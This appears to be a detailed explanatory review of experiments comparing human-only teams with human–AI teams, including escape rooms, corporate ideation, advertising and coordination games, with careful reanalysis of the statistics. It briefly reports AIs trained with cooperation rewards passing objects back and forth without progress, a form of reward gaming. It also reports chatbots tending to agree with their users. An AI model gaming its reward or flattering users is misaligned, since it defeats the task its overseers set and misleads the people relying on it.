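Mixed teams made an average of 3.78 errors per completed puzzle, compared with 7.30 for human-only teams (P = 0.05). The 3.78 comes from a table in the 2026 paper. The paper's text gives 5.78 instead, but only 3.78 fits the reported difference of 3.52.

This measure leaves out four mixed teams, most of them probably because they never completed a puzzle. If we count all errors by all teams, mixed teams averaged about 16 and human-only teams about 20, a much smaller gap. Teams that got stuck early also had fewer puzzles on which to make errors.

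Cominelli and colleagues suggest that errors may have helped the human-only teams explore the problem, while mixed teams followed the AI and explored less. The results on the photograph puzzle fit this idea, since human-only teams made 7.5 errors and mixed teams made 3.4, yet every human-only team that reached the puzzle solved it. The anagram results don't fit. The 2024 version of the paper gives the average errors on that puzzle separately for teams that later escaped and teams that failed.

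| Errors on the anagrams | Escaped | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Human-only teams | 6.5 (17 teams) | 15.3 (3 teams) |
| Mixed teams | 2.3 (38 teams) | 22.2 (19 teams) |

In both kinds of team, those that escaped had made fewer errors. The mixed teams also differed much more from one another. Most made almost no errors, while those that later failed averaged 22. Only six of the seven words are wrong answers, so a team with that many errors must have repeated wrong answers or typed something that wasn't on the list. A few very confused teams could account for much of this average, since the four failed teams with the robot averaged only 1.75 errors.

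### How a wider spread produces both records and failures

Mixed teams can have both the fastest times and the most failures even if they are no better or worse on average. In this invented example, five steady teams and five variable teams would all finish eventually, and both groups would average 1,200 seconds.

| Teams | Time needed without a limit (seconds) | Escape within 1,500 seconds | Average recorded time |
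|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1,000, 1,100, 1,200, 1,300, 1,400 | 5 of 5 | 1,200 |
| Variable | 600, 800, 1,200, 1,600, 1,800 | 3 of 5 | 1,120 |

The variable group has the two fastest teams and the only two failures. Its recorded average is also lower, because the clock stops at 1,500 seconds and the slowest teams' full times aren't recorded. The results in Pisa have the same pattern.

Whether a wider spread is bad depends on what the teams are for. Only the fastest team won hoodies, so a variable team had a better chance of winning them. A hospital would usually prefer steady teams, since one very fast emergency response doesn't make up for one that comes too late.

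However, the evidence that AI widened the spread is weak. Two tests comparing the whole distribution of total times showed no significant difference between human-only and mixed teams (P = 0.62 and 0.82). Among teams that escaped, one of the tests showed a significant difference (P = 0.046), but it was no longer significant after correction for multiple testing.

Vitry, Maeder and colleagues (2026), in *When May I Help You?*, tested a related prediction directly. In Hamburg, 28 pairs worked in an escape room with a child-sized robot that ran on GPT-4o and could take pictures of the room. For half of the pairs, the robot waited until someone said its name. For the others, it responded to everything it heard and spoke up after 90 seconds of silence. The researchers expected more extreme results with the talkative robot, because it could mislead people more, but they didn't find this. Times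 on the last puzzle varied more with the robot that waited (a standard deviation of 354 seconds against 175). The researchers suspect that only the best pairs with the talkative robot got that far, which would make their times more alike.

Thirteen of the 14 pairs with the quiet robot escaped, compared with ten of the 14 with the talkative one. The reported P of 0.077 matches a test that counts each person separately, while a test that counts pairs gives about 0.33. The experiment had no human-only pairs, so it can't show whether either robot made results more variable than without AI.

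### Which teams made good use of the agent?

Cominelli and colleagues attribute the spread to some teams quickly learning to work with the agent while others struggled to integrate it. This is plausible, and it resembles the Super Mario experiment, where an AI slightly helped highly skilled teams and harmed weaker ones. But they didn't measure integration, so the main evidence that a team integrated the agent well is that it succeeded.

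In a questionnaire after the game, students rated how connected they felt on a seven-point scale, and each extra point went with finishing 67 seconds sooner. But escaping together may have made them feel more connected. Teams whose members felt prepared for different puzzles also did better. Regular use of AI made no detectable difference. These analyses include the human-only teams, so they show what goes with success in an escape room in general, not what makes a team good at using AI.

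In a smaller study, *Exploring The Impact Of Proactive Generative AI Agent Roles*, Mukhopadhyay, Salubre and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at how teams used their agent. Six groups of four people each played three digital escape rooms. In one of the rooms, an AI called Ava joined as an extra member and offered an idea every three minutes. About half of Ava's ideas connected the right parts of the puzzle, but none gave the solution. Some groups relied on Ava at first and later became more selective. Others grew dependent and then disillusioned, and some soon became frustrated and stopped paying attention. Working with an agent like this seems to involve learning when to ignore it.

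The analysis ranked all 18 sessions by score, with higher ranks for better results. Sessions with Ava had an average rank of 4.7, compared with 9.3 for sessions without AI, although the difference wasn't statistically significant (P = 0.07). Participants also reported a higher workload with Ava. Ava didn't replace anyone in these groups, so losing a person can't explain the lower scores.

### A box, an avatar and a robot

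The three agents in Pisa used the same model, instructions and voice. The box was a computer without a face. The robot, Abel, was a lifelike, youthful-looking humanoid, and the avatar was a similar figure on a screen. Neither moved its face or gestured during the game.

Cominelli and colleagues see a possible "uncanny valley" in the results, because teams with the avatar escaped least often. The idea is that people feel uneasy about figures that look almost human, but not about ones that look clearly artificial or fully human. The evidence here is thin. Escape rates didn't differ significantly between any of the three agents, and even the largest difference, between the avatar and the robot, has a P of 0.15. Ratings of how human-like the agents were didn't differ significantly either. The researchers had also considered beforehand that the robot might be the unsettling one, so they could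 have used the same theory to explain the opposite result.

Teams with the robot finished fastest, in an average of 1,029 seconds, about three minutes ahead of human-only teams. The regression treats each student as a separate observation, but treating each team as one observation gives a P of roughly 0.09. The robot also had the best result of the three agents, so its lead may be luck.

People's messages to the robot averaged 19 words, compared with 11 for the box, and they more often used the robot's name and gave it orders, including one to shut up. Some of this difference may come from the instructions rather than the robot's body. They introduced both the robot and the avatar as Abel but called the box only "the artificial agent", so players had no name to use for it.

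Other research on physical form is mixed. *Exploring the role of embodiment on intimacy perception* (2026) cites a survey by Li in which physical robots did better than virtual agents in 73% of cases. But in *Botson* (2026), people found GPT-4o more helpful as a voice alone than in a robot's body (4.33 against 2.83), partly because the voice-only version sounded more natural, so the voice may matter more than the body.

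### One person fewer and a model from 2024

The mixed teams had an AI but only two people to search the room, recognise Nicosia and think of ideas. Cominelli and colleagues didn't test pairs without an AI, so they can't separate the effect of adding an AI from the effect of losing a person. If such pairs would have escaped 50% of the time, the AI helped considerably but didn't fully replace the third person. If they would have escaped 80% of the time, the AI made them less likely to escape.

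The model is also old, and AI has improved greatly since spring 2024. A current model that could see the screen and follow the whole conversation wouldn't depend on players to describe the puzzles correctly. Cominelli and colleagues are collecting new data with an agent that is better at recognising objects and detecting speech. Better perception should help most with the photograph and the code, and less with hints that players have to find by moving objects around the room. Players would also still have to decide when to trust the agent's advice.

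## Experiments in which AI raised team performance

In the Pisa escape room, teams with ChatGPT got out less often than human-only teams, though the gap could have been due to chance. Experiments that used similar models for office work, such as planning a new product or writing articles, have mostly had better results. *AI-Team*, a Warwick Business School article by one of the researchers who ran the Procter & Gamble experiment, presents that experiment as a challenge to the view that teams with AI do worse even when the AI outperforms people.

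AI lowered team performance in the Super Mario experiment. The Procter & Gamble results show that this doesn't always happen, but they are much clearer for people who worked alone than for teams.

### One person or two, with or without AI

Between May and July 2024, Procter & Gamble employees spent a day in an online workshop developing ideas, such as new products or packaging, for their own business units. *The Cybernetic Teammate* analyses the results of 791 of them. The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in a pair, with or without a GPT-4 chatbot. Each pair had one person from research and development (R&D) and one from the commercial side.

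Each person or pair thought of five ideas, chose one and turned it into a proposal. Experts then rated the proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used AI. In the table, quality and emotions are measured in standard deviations from the average for people who worked alone without AI. The time figures come from the 2025 working paper version of *The Cybernetic Teammate*, which covers 776 people.

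| | One person | Two people | One person with AI | Two people with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 154 | 115 | 155 | 126 |
| Quality | 0 | +0.24 | +0.37 | +0.39 |
| Working time | Baseline | Similar | −16.4% | −12.7% |
| Length in words | 381 | 412 | 886 | 925 |
| Rated in the top 10% | 5.8% | 9.5% | 7.7% | 15.0% |
| Change in positive emotions | 0 | +0.27 | +0.46 | +0.64 |
| Change in negative emotions | 0 | +0.14 | −0.23 | −0.24 |

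AI clearly helped people who worked alone, but its effect on pairs is less certain. Pairs with AI scored 0.15 standard deviations higher than pairs without it, a gap that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.24). The data are compatible with effects from a loss of 0.10 standard deviations to a gain of 0.39.

Only a very large experiment could reliably detect such a small gain. *Too Late to Prune* (2026), an experiment on generative AI and creative decisions, had 148 teams of three students, with about 30 teams per condition. That gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.74 standard deviations. The same chance of detecting a difference of 0.15 would require about 700 teams per condition.

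The experts might also have been impressed by longer proposals, since AI more than doubled their length. This is less likely because the researchers found no link between length and quality ratings among people without AI. But few of those people would have written a proposal as long as the typical one with AI, so this finding doesn't fully rule out an effect of length.

Employees with AI also had an hour's training before the task, while the others had theirs afterwards. Only 38% of those with AI used the researchers' suggested prompts, and the rest did just as well, so the prompts probably didn't cause the gain. The training may still have made people more enthusiastic.

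### What the second person added

Adding a second person raised quality by 0.24 standard deviations without AI, but by only 0.02 with AI. Both estimates are too imprecise to show that people with AI no longer need a partner. Judging by the published standard errors, the effect of adding a second person with AI could be anywhere from −0.20 to +0.24. The drop from 0.24 to 0.02 could also be due to chance (p ≈ 0.17).

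AI improved the quality of pairs' work about 40% as much as it improved the quality of solo work. The researchers suggest that 40% of the solo improvement comes from help that is useful to anyone, and the other 60% from the AI doing what a human partner would otherwise do. For example, an engineer working alone can ask the AI what shoppers want, while an engineer in a pair can already ask a colleague from marketing. They describe the split as a rough guide.

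Poorer coordination could produce the same numbers. If the AI's help raised a pair's performance by 0.37, but the partners lost 0.22 because they talked less or pursued conflicting aims, the net gain would still be 0.15. The researchers transcribed the pairs' conversations, but the published results don't include a count of coordination failures, so the experiment can't show whether process loss grew.

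The strongest argument for keeping the second person is that pairs with AI were more likely than people working alone with AI to produce a proposal in the top 10%. About 19 of the 126 pairs did so, compared with about 12 of the 155 people working alone. Warwick Business School's statement that teams with AI were three times as likely to reach the top 10% is roughly true in comparison with people who worked alone without AI. Pairs with AI were only 1.6 times as likely as pairs without AI to do so, and that difference isn't statistically significant.

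The advantage also disappears if the company counts its employees' time. Two people who work separately with AI write two proposals. If each has a 7.7% chance of reaching the top 10%, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − 0.077)² = 14.8%

This is almost the same as the 15.0% for a pair with AI, and takes about as much staff time. But the company would have to recognise the better proposal, which people may find hard. Pairs without AI picked the best of their own five ideas about 50% of the time, compared with roughly 37% for people and pairs with AI. Picking at random would succeed 20% of the time.

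The researchers suggest that people who used AI may have judged their ideas less critically because chatbots tend to agree with their users, or may have understood the ideas less well because they hadn't come up with them on their own. The ideas they chose were still better on average, because AI had improved all five.

### Expertise and emotions

R&D staff who worked alone without AI tended to propose technical solutions, while commercial staff tended to propose marketing ones. This difference disappeared among those who used AI. Pairs without AI also tended to make proposals that were either technical or commercial, perhaps because the more influential partner got their way. Pairs with AI made more proposals that fell in between.

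The evidence for the change in pairs is weaker. The bimodality coefficient, which is higher when scores form two separate clusters, fell from 0.564 in pairs without AI to 0.482 in pairs with AI. But a flat distribution has a coefficient of about 0.555, so even the pairs without AI were barely in the range that suggests two clusters.

AI seems to have helped pairs most when neither partner regularly developed new products. These pairs scored 0.02 above the baseline without AI and 0.33 above it with AI. When at least one partner did this work regularly, the scores were 0.31 without AI and 0.40 with it. These estimates are imprecise, but the pattern is the opposite of that in the Super Mario experiment, where weaker teams lost the most. Unlike the computer player in that experiment, a chatbot can explain things to an inexperienced employee who asks.

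People with AI reported more enthusiasm, energy and excitement after the task, and less anxiety, frustration and distress. Novelty may explain some of this, since the employees had signed up for a programme to learn about generative AI and only some of them got to use it in the first task. People with AI were also 9.2 percentage points less likely to expect their proposal to reach the top 10%, so their good mood didn't make them overconfident.

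Proposals written with AI resembled each other more than those written without it. According to Warwick Business School, they were still more varied than the ones ChatGPT produced without human input. The similarity is a drawback for a company that wants many different ideas, even if the proposals' average quality is high.

### One ChatGPT for the team or one each

Larger teams also did better with AI. In *Generative AI Enhances Team Performance and Reduces Need for Traditional Teams*, Li, Zhou and Mikel-Hong (2024) randomly assigned 435 people to 122 teams of three to five. Teams had no AI (142 people), one shared ChatGPT (150) or one ChatGPT for each member (143). Every team wrote a set of articles about job hunting for students and a digital strategy for a traditional chain of shops. Six people rated each piece of work from 1 to 10 without knowing which teams had used AI.

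| | Average quality |
|---|---|
| Human-only teams | 5.59 |
| Teams sharing one ChatGPT | 5.99 |
| Teams with one ChatGPT each | 5.97 |
| One person with ChatGPT | 5.22 |

AI raised quality by 0.42 points after adjustment for differences between the teams (P < 0.01). This is better evidence of a benefit to teams than the Procter & Gamble result. But the analysis counts each team's two pieces of work as separate observations, which may overstate the precision of the estimate. The human-only teams also got to improve their work with ChatGPT after submitting it. If they knew this in advance, some may have saved their effort for later.

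The AI didn't save time. Teams whose members each had their own ChatGPT took slightly longer than teams that shared one (P < 0.10), possibly because they had more material to combine. If four people each ask a chatbot how to modernise a chain of shops, they may get four plans and have to choose one or merge them. A team that shares one ChatGPT has to agree on what to ask, but everyone then starts from the same answer.

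Li and colleagues report a ratio of 1,355 to 1 in favour of the extra ChatGPTs having no effect. This ratio depends heavily on how large an effect the researchers treated as possible before they saw the data. Their estimated range, from a loss of 0.30 points to a gain of 0.17, is more informative. Extra access may have helped a little, but probably much less than the first ChatGPT did.

They also used the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, to see how evenly members used ChatGPT in teams with one ChatGPT each. The coefficient is 0 if three people each write 100 words to ChatGPT, and 0.47 if one writes 240 and the others write 30 each. Teams with less even use produced better work, so Li and colleagues suggest having one or two "AI specialists" on a team.

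That advice goes further than the evidence. The result held for the length of people's messages to ChatGPT but not for the number of exchanges. Teams also did better when they wrote more to ChatGPT in total, and one member who wrote very long messages would have raised both the total and the inequality. The researchers didn't assign anyone to be a specialist, so the better teams may simply have had a member who was good at the task.

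Teams whose members each had their own ChatGPT had more very good and more very bad results than teams that shared one. Larger teams, teams with higher average IQ and teams whose members knew each other better seemed to gain more from individual access. Most of these differences are only weakly significant, and the researchers examined three team characteristics and three measures of performance, so some may be due to chance.

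### More advertisements per person, fewer per pair

*Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments, in which Americans recruited online made advertisements for a think tank's annual report. In October 2024, 2,310 people completed the task, each working for 40 minutes with either another person or an AI agent that ran on GPT-4o. The analysis covers 2,234 of them and excludes those whose human partner dropped out.

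The partners shared a chat window and a workspace for one advertisement at a time. The AI could do almost everything a person could, including writing text and choosing or generating images, but it couldn't submit an advertisement. The software prompted the AI every ten seconds to act or wait. The researchers didn't tell participants until afterwards whether their partner was a person or an AI, but 94.5% of those with an AI guessed correctly.

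| | Two people | One person and an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisements per person | 3.9 | 5.8 |
| Advertisements per pair | 7.6 | 5.8 |

People paired with an AI each made 50% more advertisements than people paired with another person. But a pair of one person and an AI made 24% fewer advertisements in total than a pair of two people. Output per person matters more to a company that pays for each hour of human work, while output per pair matters more to one that wants as many advertisements as possible from a team in 40 minutes.

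Nobody in the experiment worked alone, so neither figure measures how much the AI contributed. If a person alone would have made 5 advertisements, the AI added 0.8 and a human partner added 2.6, but if a person alone would have made 6.5, the AI reduced output by 0.7. Some of the gain per person may also come from the submission rules, because two people had to agree before submitting each advertisement, while a person with an AI could submit without its approval.

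Leaving out pairs in which someone dropped out makes human partners look more reliable than they were. This affected 14% of the human pairs.

People working with an AI sent it 56% more messages than people sent a human partner. About 47% of their messages were about the task, compared with 38% in human pairs, and about 46% were social or emotional, compared with about 56% in human pairs. A person with an AI might ask it to generate a picture of someone at a desk, while people in human pairs apologised for having gone to get coffee. People with an AI also made 73% fewer edits to the text and left about 58% of the writing to the AI. In human pairs, the average is 50% by definition.

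An AI doesn't need reassurance, so less social talk with one isn't necessarily a sign of worse teamwork. In human pairs, people who sent a larger share of social and emotional messages made more advertisements. The friendly messages may have helped them work together, or people may have congratulated each other more often because they were finishing more ads. Ju and Aral conclude that sticking to the task made people with an AI more productive, but their estimates don't support this. The coefficient for task-related messages is −4.19 in human pairs and 4.69 higher in pairs with an AI, which makes it +0.5 for those pairs, too close to zero to distinguish from chance. Task-related messages were associated with higher ratings for text and images.

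The effect on quality depended on the type of work. On a seven-point scale, raters scored the text 0.32 points higher when one partner was an AI, but the images 0.14 points lower. They were equally likely to say they would click on the advertisements whether or not one partner was an AI. Ju and Aral think GPT-4o was good at writing but poor at judging which images would appeal to people. Newer models may not have that weakness.

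The researchers then ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X, where users saw them almost five million times. Advertisements from the two kinds of pair did equally well. The data are compatible with a click rate anywhere from 6% lower to 4% higher for advertisements made with an AI, so a large difference is unlikely. Ju and Aral calculate that better text raised the click rate by about 1%, but the total effect was close to zero.

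The AI also made the advertisements' text more alike, and people who left more of the writing to it produced less distinctive text. An advertiser who wants to try many approaches and keep the best would get less variety from these pairs.

### Adding an AI or replacing a person

These experiments make it possible to compare adding an AI to a team with putting one in a person's place.

| Experiment | Human-only team | AI added | AI instead of teammates |
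|---|---|---|---|
| Procter & Gamble, quality in standard deviations | +0.24 | +0.39 | +0.37 |
| Li and colleagues, quality out of 10 | 5.59 | 5.99 or 5.97 | 5.22 |
| Ju and Aral, advertisements per pair | 7.6 | Not tested | 5.8 |

The Procter & Gamble experiment offers the fairest comparison because the researchers randomly assigned people to all the groups. People working alone with an AI did about as well as pairs with an AI, and at least as well as pairs without AI. Replacing a partner with an AI therefore caused no detectable loss in performance. But unlike in the Super Mario experiment, nobody lost a partner halfway through the task.

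In the experiment by Li and colleagues, adding an AI helped, but one person with an AI did worse than a human-only team. In that comparison, the AI replaced two to four people instead of one. The 139 people who worked alone also took part in a separate experiment, so they may have differed from the people in the teams. They finished much sooner, and the performance gap was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for time. That doesn't prove that they would have caught up by working longer, because people who spend more time may also be more conscientious, and those who stopped early may have run out of ideas.

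Whether replacing people with AI lowers a team's output therefore depends partly on how many people are replaced and how researchers measure output. An extra person matters more for the number of advertisements a team produces than for the quality of a single proposal.

### Why AI helped here but not in other teams

The experiments in which AI raised team performance differ in several ways from those in which it lowered performance, so comparing them can't show which difference changed the outcome. The table separates the explanations that researchers have tested within a single experiment from those that rest on comparing different experiments.

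| Possible reason for the better results | Tested or inferred? |
|---|---|
| People write or think instead of moving at the same time | Inferred |
| Nobody loses their place to the AI | Tested at Procter & Gamble, with little difference between adding and replacing |
| The team has no established routine to break | Inferred |
| People can divide the work or take turns | Inferred |
| The AI is good at the particular task | Partly tested by Ju and Aral, who compared text with images |

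The type of task is a plausible reason why AI helped some teams and hurt others. When two game characters run for the same carrot and collide, they can't recover the lost time, but if an AI and a person both rewrite the same headline, the person can restore the better version before submitting it. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) points out that in a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone, but content creation was an exception. The pooled experiments also differed in other ways, so the type of task may not explain the exception.

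Simultaneous action can't fully explain why AI lowers some teams' performance. Players in the emergency-dispatch game NeoCITIES also acted at the same time, yet teams of humans and AI far outscored human-only teams. A screen that showed everyone what was still needed probably helped. Whether teammates can see and correct what the AI does may matter more than whether they have to act at the same time.

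The evidence about routines is also indirect. Most of the Procter & Gamble partners didn't know each other, and Ju and Aral paired strangers, so these teams had few shared habits for AI to disrupt. A team that has worked together for years might react differently. Li and colleagues' results weakly suggest that teams whose members know each other gain more from extra AI access, but people can know each other without having shared routines. Having no routines doesn't guarantee a good result either, since the drone crews with a computer pilot had none to disrupt and still worked less efficiently at the targets.

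A team can easily divide the work when one person can outline a strategy while another asks ChatGPT for examples. None of these experiments compared a task that people could divide with an otherwise identical one that they couldn't. Ju and Aral found that people who left more of the writing to the AI produced better text but fewer advertisements. The researchers didn't control how much people delegated, so this doesn't show that delegation caused either result.

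The simplest explanation for the better text is that the AI writes well. That ability could also hide a coordination problem, as in the packing example at the start. None of the three experiments reports how well the AI would have done alone, so they cannot show whether the teams made full use of its ability.

Direct evidence on coordination is limited. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* contrasts the Procter & Gamble gains with work by Schmutz and colleagues, who found that adding AI to teams often reduces coordination, communication and trust. But in the experiment by Li and colleagues, teams with and without AI rated their coordination about the same, and teams with AI were more confident. However, people may not notice when they duplicate work, so a questionnaire could miss some coordination failures.

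*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025) measured one part of coordination more directly, in an experiment with 1,475 people in 281 groups. Each group had to choose the best city for a sports event, and could find it only by combining information that was split among the members. For example, one member might know that a city had a good stadium, and another that it had enough hotels. Some groups had GPT-4o as a facilitator. It got the least active members to take part more, and the groups shared more information. But they didn't make significantly better decisions, and neither did groups with a human facilitator. Alsobay suggests that too much of the information still went unshared.

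## Changing the AI or the team's procedures

Comparing human–AI teams with human-only teams can show that AI makes a difference, but rarely why. Researchers can test a proposed cause more directly by changing only one feature of the AI or of how the team works.

### An AI that runs the discussion

The AI facilitator in Alsobay's city-choice experiment improved the process but not the decisions. The table compares it with no help, a human facilitator and a short reminder to share information. Neither the AI nor the human facilitators knew anything about the cities.

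| | No help | Reminder | Human facilitator | AI facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every member added a new fact | 39% | 44% | 47% | 61% |
| The facts mentioned favoured the best city | 60% | 48% | 47% | 63% |
| The group chose the best city | 31% | 21% | 30% | 23% |

The AI wrote to the group every 90 seconds and addressed particular members in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for human facilitators. Groups with the AI mentioned 2.9 more of the 30 facts, on average, than groups without help.

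The results are compatible with anything from a drop of about 23 percentage points in correct decisions to a gain of about 6, compared with no help. Unshared facts were only part of the problem, because many groups chose the wrong city even when the facts they had mentioned favoured the right one. Each member's briefing had made the same second-best city look best, and groups' choices were more closely linked to what they heard about that city than to what they heard about the best one.

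Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, had more success with a similar task. They asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three job candidates. Their facilitator, which ran on GPT-5, didn't know the candidates' ratings either. When someone wrote a message, the facilitator scored three possible responses from 0 to 100: summarising the discussion, encouraging a quiet member to contribute, or arguing for another candidate. It responded only if one scored above 70.

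Without a facilitator, 15 of 46 groups (33%) agreed on the right candidate. With one, 26 of 46 (57%) did, whether it wrote to the whole group or to each member privately. Some of this improvement may come from more agreement rather than better judgement, because Córdova and colleagues counted a group as correct only if all three members chose the right candidate, and facilitation made unanimous votes much more likely. Alsobay used the majority's choice, which would have counted a group as correct if two of its three members chose the right candidate.

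The task was also easier. Members' information pointed to different candidates, so one member presumably favoured the right candidate from the start. Members had instructions to choose the candidate with the most "exceptional" ratings, which they could count. The newer model, the better-timed messages or the arguments for other candidates may have helped too, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to tell which of these mattered.

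People preferred the facilitator that wrote to the whole group. They rated it higher on seven of eight questions, although both versions led to the same number of correct decisions.

### An AI that keeps out of the way

An AI teammate might cause fewer coordination failures if it avoided tasks its partner was already doing. Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this with 287 people in a game where a person and an AI catch moving targets worth up to 15 points each. A target disappears once either player catches it, so the other player may have moved toward it for nothing.

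The researchers built five versions of the AI, which all planned up to three catches ahead but differed in how they took the person into account. Each participant played with two versions and chose a favourite. The percentages are how often people chose each version over the other one they had tried.

| Version | How it behaved | Chosen with up to 5 targets | Chosen with up to 15 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
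| Ignorant | Ignored what the person was doing | 20% | 23% |
| Omit | Left alone the targets in the person's path | 65% | 62% |
| Divide | Like Omit, but stayed in the other half of the field | 49% | 68% |
| Delay | Like Omit, but paused between catches for about as long as the person did | 50% | 54% |
| Bottom-Feeder | Like Omit, but went for the least valuable targets | 67% | 44% |

The Ignorant version scored the most points itself and took the most targets that the person was already chasing. People scored worst with it, but their teams did about as well as any others. Teams with Ignorant had the highest average score when there were few targets, just ahead of teams with Omit. When there were many targets, teams with Omit were slightly ahead, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

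Having the AI leave the person's targets alone improved the process and made the AI more popular, but it didn't clearly improve performance. This may be because when the AI takes a 10-point target that the person was chasing, the team still gets the 10 points and loses only the person's time.

People's choices depended more on how equal the two scores were than on how high they were. They disliked falling behind the AI more than being ahead of it. Predictability may also matter. In pilot tests, people found the AI erratic if it changed its plan for a small gain and rigid if it changed only for a very large one, so Mayer and colleagues made it switch only to plans at least 20% better.

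The AI's personality can also affect the work. Ju and Aral's *Personality pairing improves human-AI collaboration* (2025) randomly varied the personality of AI partners that helped people make advertisements. The combination of the person's and the AI's traits affected both teamwork and the quality of the advertisements. However, the researchers couldn't randomly assign people's personalities, so other differences between people might explain why some combinations worked better.

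### Guessing the partner's intentions

A more ambitious remedy is an AI that works out what its partner is trying to do. In *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), 68 people made burgers with an AI in a virtual kitchen with narrow aisles. The AI combined fixed rules with GPT-4o mini. In half of each person's games, the model regularly described the person's habits in writing and used this description to adjust the AI's behaviour. For example, if the person preferred preparing ingredients, the AI could concentrate on serving burgers.

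The researchers also varied who could send messages. The table shows the average of people's best scores in three games with each version of the AI.

| Who could send messages | AI without a model of the person | AI with a model of the person |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 164 | 165 |
| Only the AI | 169 | 170 |
| Only the person | 176 | 169 |
| Nobody | 177 | 181 |

Scores didn't significantly improve when the AI modelled the person's habits. In an earlier test with a computer partner, the AI averaged 136 with such a model and 116 without it, but with only ten games per version, the difference could be due to chance. The clearest benefit was in satisfaction, as people felt that the AI understood them better when it modelled their habits.

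Teams in which both sides could send messages scored lowest, about 15 points (the value of one lettuce burger) behind teams without messages. Participants said messaging was extra work, but most sent fewer than one message per game, so sending them can't have taken much time. The AI's messages may have distracted participants. Each group had only 16 to 18 people, so differences between the groups may also explain part of the gap.

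In the Super Mario experiment, the computer player's silence may have made coordination harder. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that text messages might not have helped in such a fast game. Speech might work better, because players could listen without looking away from their characters.

### Training an AI with partners who adapt

When a person and an AI adapt to each other at the same time, they can fail to coordinate, just as two people who meet in a corridor may both step to the same side and then both step to the other. *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar problem in a kitchen game where a person and an AI had to settle on one of three salads without talking.

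The researchers began with simple programs that took no account of their partners. They trained a second set of programs to adapt to the first, and then trained the final AI with the second set, so it practised with partners that responded to its behaviour. Two AIs that learn together from the start can develop arbitrary signals that nobody else understands. Training in stages is meant to prevent this, because each new program works with several partners that are no longer learning.

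In a test with 25 people, this AI completed the task more successfully than AIs trained in other ways, and people found it more responsive.

Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, trained an AI to work with two people at once. They first created a collection of simulated teams that coordinated in different ways. While the final AI was training, a program estimated how closely its current team resembled each team in the collection, and calculated

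Q = Σ pₘSₘ

Here *pₘ* is the estimated probability that the current play comes from team *m*, and *Sₘ* is that team's quality from 0 to 1. Suppose the collection has a good team with quality 0.9 and a poor one with quality 0.3. If the current play has a 25% chance of coming from the good team, Q is 0.45. If that chance rises to 75%, Q rises to 0.75, and the AI is rewarded based on the 0.30 increase. It also earns points for completing the task.

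Cooperation is hard to reward. When the researchers rewarded AIs for passing objects to each other, some passed the objects back and forth without getting any closer to finishing a dish.

In a test with 30 people, teams with the new AI performed better than teams with AIs trained by competing methods. Both training methods therefore seem to improve performance as well as satisfaction. This fits the results from the simulated drone crews, which did best with an experimenter who asked for information at the right moments. But Sheng and Paleja, like Biswas and colleagues, compared AIs with other AIs, so their results don't show whether better training would let human–AI teams catch up with human-only teams.

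### Roles and approvals in a simulated team

Changing the team's procedures may help even if the AI stays the same. Kotalwar, Das and Rosé (2026) tested this with 1,482 computer simulations in *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration*. The "human" members were copies of the same language model as the AI, instructed to act as a data analyst or a researcher, so the results are predictions about human–AI teams rather than evidence of how people behave.

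The simulated teams answered questions about archaeological data, such as which century copper use first peaked in. The researchers tried two procedures. In one, teams began by recording who knew what, who was responsible for what and what evidence the answer needed. In the other, certain actions required a particular member's approval. When the researchers combined the two, the teams chose the approvers themselves.

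The AI scored 0.71 out of 1 when it worked alone. The teams scored as follows.

| Simulated colleagues | No set procedure | Shared record only | Approvals only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data analyst | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Researcher | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Both | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.76 |

The three-member team scored 0.08 lower than the AI alone. With both procedures, its score rose by 0.13, putting it 0.05 ahead of the AI. That lead is no larger than the standard error of either score, so the evidence that the team recovered its loss is stronger than the evidence that it beat the AI alone. The two-member teams' gains are also small compared with their standard errors.

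One of the copper examples shows how the procedures could help. In the unstructured team, the simulated analyst asked for better evidence, but the AI ignored the request and wrongly placed the first peak in the 9th century BCE instead of the 35th. In the structured team, the analyst checked how the AI was defining a peak before it wrote its answer.

The procedures also led the three-member team to share the initiative more evenly, but tripled its messages from about 6 to 18 per session. Simulated colleagues don't get tired of reading messages or have trouble arranging meetings, so Kotalwar and colleagues' results may underestimate the burden on people.

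### Procedures and training for people

Some human teams have asked for similar changes. In *We Ran a Research Sprint with AI* (Sankaran and Banerjee, 2026), three teams of four researchers had 100 minutes to produce a paper with AI tools. Members often worked with the AI separately and then struggled to understand and combine the results. Afterwards, they wanted a way to share their AI sessions, and they wanted to complete the stages one after another. This was a pilot without a comparison group, so it can't show whether those changes would have helped.

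An imposed procedure can also make things worse. In *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration*, 194 pairs of employees at the clothing retailer Gap wrote plans for using AI in their departments. Everyone had Microsoft's Copilot assistant. In the morning, pairs could use it however they liked, but in the afternoon, pairs had to meet by video, discuss the plan aloud and have Copilot write a draft from the transcript.

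| | Free use | Set procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that produced a document | 93 of 97 | 71 of 97 |
| Average quality out of 22 | 15.6 | 10.7 |
| Average length in words | 740 | 454 |

Teams using the set procedure performed much worse, and their members were no more satisfied. The AI that graded the documents tended to favour longer ones, and adjusting for length reduces the gap from about 5 points to 3.3. Afternoon tiredness may also have contributed, though the gap is about three times as large as the biggest time-of-day effects the researchers found in earlier studies.

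Many pairs couldn't follow the procedure because they had trouble connecting. Pairs that followed it averaged 12.5 points, almost the same as pairs that couldn't meet at all (12.3). This suggests that the discussion and the AI draft may not have been the main problem. However, the pairs that met may have differed from the rest in other ways.

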